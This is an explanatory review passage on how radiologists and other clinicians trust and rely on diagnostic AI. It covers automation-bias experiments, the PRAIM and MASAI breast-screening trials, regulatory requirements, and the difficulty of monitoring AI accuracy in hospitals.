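*Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) examined what trust depends on. Twelve British radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports each read 18 sets of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays. They saw the AI's heatmaps first and then its answer, "pathology" or "no pathology", without a confidence figure. Their trust was higher when they agreed with the AI, especially with its heatmap (rank correlation 0.52 to 0.58).

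It is sensible for radiographers to trust the AI less when it disagrees with them, but this makes trust a poor guide in the cases where advice could help most. If the AI finds a fracture that a radiographer missed, the radiographer's trust in it falls. We can't tell from the study how often this happened, because the reference diagnosis was the radiographers' own most common answer, and their agreement with one another was only fair to moderate. The finding is also relevant to the score that Parra and colleagues built from a doctor's markings, since a heatmap that matches the reader's opinion may raise trust without adding any information.

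Clinicians can also miss correct diagnoses by relying on AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment in which dermatologists gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's advice. In 1,384 decisions they were wrong at first and the AI was right, and they changed to the right answer in only 139 of them. In another 569 they were right at first and the AI was wrong, and they gave up the right answer in 82. Across these cases, the advice produced a net gain of 57 correct diagnoses, while following the AI every time would have produced a net gain of 815.

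Readers in other experiments were far more easily misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the supposed AI seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Because the suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, the fall may be a different size in a real clinic.

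Heatmaps can reduce this effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they lowered the rate of biased decisions among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0% when researchers had manipulated the AI's output. About one in six manipulated cases still misled senior radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning from a language model helped radiologists rely on the model more appropriately, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of ten readers in which high model confidence was associated with correct decisions, but a well-written rationale could still persuade readers to accept a wrong suggestion.

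Stated trust can move in the opposite direction from behaviour. Lester and colleagues report that the histogram raised the pharmacists' trust but made them follow the AI less often. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reviews a telehealth experiment on sore throats in which clinicians agreed more with the AI while reporting less trust in it. A hospital that evaluated either display by questionnaire would have misjudged how much clinicians relied on the AI.

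A rise in trust is also hard to interpret when nobody checks whether the decisions are correct. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that a model had drawn on MRI scans. With an uncertainty display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time they spent on each scan fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The display may have directed them to the doubtful parts of the outline, or it may have reassured them enough to check less. Ratings of trust and quality aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

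Measuring reliance directly requires a reliable reference diagnosis. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants appeared to rely too much on the AI in 15.6% of trials. Leaving out 23 ambiguous images lowered this to 11.4%. An independent radiologist standard then changed the labels of five of the remaining 27 images, which reclassified 101 trials from overreliance to appropriate reliance and 51 the other way. By these figures, the final rate was about 8%, roughly half the original, although the participants' decisions had not changed.

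### Letting the score decide who reads

The largest prospective tests come from breast screening, where programmes already use two readers and can vary how many read each mammogram. PRAIM, a German study that Eisemann and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. It used software from Vara, the company whose system Leibig and colleagues had tested on stored mammograms. The software labelled examinations as normal when its confidence in that result was high. It also alerted radiologists to look again when they had judged an examination unsuspicious but it had rated the examination highly suspicious.

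Two radiologists still read every mammogram. In the AI group, at least one of them used the software, and in the comparison group neither did. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses among 260,739 women in the AI group, or about 0.8 per 1,000. That is most of the difference in detection rate between the groups, although the second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. The gain therefore came mainly from the software's confident positive predictions, as in the simulation by Leibig and colleagues.

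Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had labelled normal. A programme that relied on the AI alone to clear these women would have missed those cancers at that screening. The true number of cancers in examinations labelled normal could be higher, because radiologists who used the software saw the label before deciding and may have looked less carefully as a result.

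PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and they may have chosen differently for easy and difficult cases. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the readers and the AI's prediction, but this can't account for differences that nobody recorded. The study also can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the labels, since the same radiologists saw both.

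The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms that the software gave a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading.

Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more does not show that women fare better. The MASAI researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. In 2026 they reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI may not have reduced interval cancers, but a large increase is unlikely. This is the best evidence so far that a programme can safely let an AI's score decide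 how many people read an image.

Every woman in the MASAI trial had at least one radiologist look at her mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that a screening programme can do without readers. Radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the more suspicious images. Because the trial compared the whole arrangement with double reading, it can't separate the benefit of how readers were allocated from the benefit of the marks.

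Results outside screening are less encouraging. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments in which clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. Only two of the 45 studies in their review took place in real clinics.

### What regulators ask for

A radiologist quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, sets out the most relevant provisions of the main European and US rules, and none specifically requires a device to display a confidence figure or withhold an answer.

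The European Union's AI Act requires evidence about the device as a whole. Under Article 15, high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, and providers must test and declare their accuracy. Article 13 requires instructions that allow users to interpret the output, so a provider that displays "92%" should explain what the number means. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

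In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future changes to the device, how the manufacturer will test them, and what results they must achieve. It could allow the manufacturer to recalibrate a confidence figure when the data drift. If the new version fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer should not release it. Extending the device to patients its authorisation does not cover may require a new application.

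These rules give manufacturers much freedom in choosing which measures to report. A developer could report a high AUROC for detecting disease and publish nothing about how well the model's confidence separates correct predictions from errors. Kelly therefore proposes that hospitals also require calibration results, both overall and for each group of patients, and evidence that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data. A hospital would check these at least once a year and after every update, and could suspend the device if the results got materially worse.

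Kelly suggests that a statistically significant rise in calibration error could count as a material breach, but notes that many of the measures have no accepted threshold. Significance depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose answers given with 90% confidence used to be right 90% of the time. A fall to 85% would not be significant in a hospital with 100 such answers, but a fall to 89% would be in a network of hospitals with 10,000. The contract would need to specify how large a change matters to patients and how certain the hospital must be that the change is real.

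### Why monitoring is hard

Measuring calibration error or failure detection requires knowing the true diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether a patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. Hospitals therefore mostly confirm diagnoses for patients whom someone already suspected of being ill.

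The problem is worst when an AI clears patients alone. Suppose it clears 600 of 1,000 X-rays, including six that show pneumonia, and doctors find pneumonia in 60 of the other 400 patients. If the six recover at home or go to another hospital, the records will include only the 60 cases the doctors found. The AI will appear to have missed nobody, although it missed 6 of the 66 patients with pneumonia, or 9%.

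A hospital can look for such errors by having doctors read a random sample of the cleared images. The doctors should not know that the AI has cleared them, since that could influence their reading. The sample has to be large. If 1% of the cleared patients are ill and doctors read 60 of the 600 images, the sample has a 53% chance of including no ill patients. Reading enough images to be confident of a low error rate uses up part of the time the AI was supposed to save.

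In cancer screening, the diagnosis may come years after the test. The MASAI trial could not count interval cancers until the women's next screening was due. The manufacturer may have updated the software by then, so the results may describe a version that hospitals no longer use.

Kelly recommends tracking the average entropy of the outputs and the share of cases in which the AI declines to answer, both of which are available immediately because they don't require a diagnosis. If a model that normally refers 30% of its cases begins to refer 45%, the hospital has good reason to investigate. The cause may be a new scanner or more difficult patients. A steady rate is only weak evidence that the model is still accurate, because if a network relies on a shortcut, its confidence scores can stay just as high while its answers get worse.

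Clinicians' behaviour can change too. Only one of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed followed how clinicians used AI over time, and none gave them feedback on their performance. To monitor reliance on AI, a hospital would have to record the doctor's opinion before the AI's answer appears, then the final decision, and eventually the diagnosis. Without the initial opinion, the hospital can't tell whether a doctor who agrees with a wrong answer was misled by the AI or would have made the same mistake alone.
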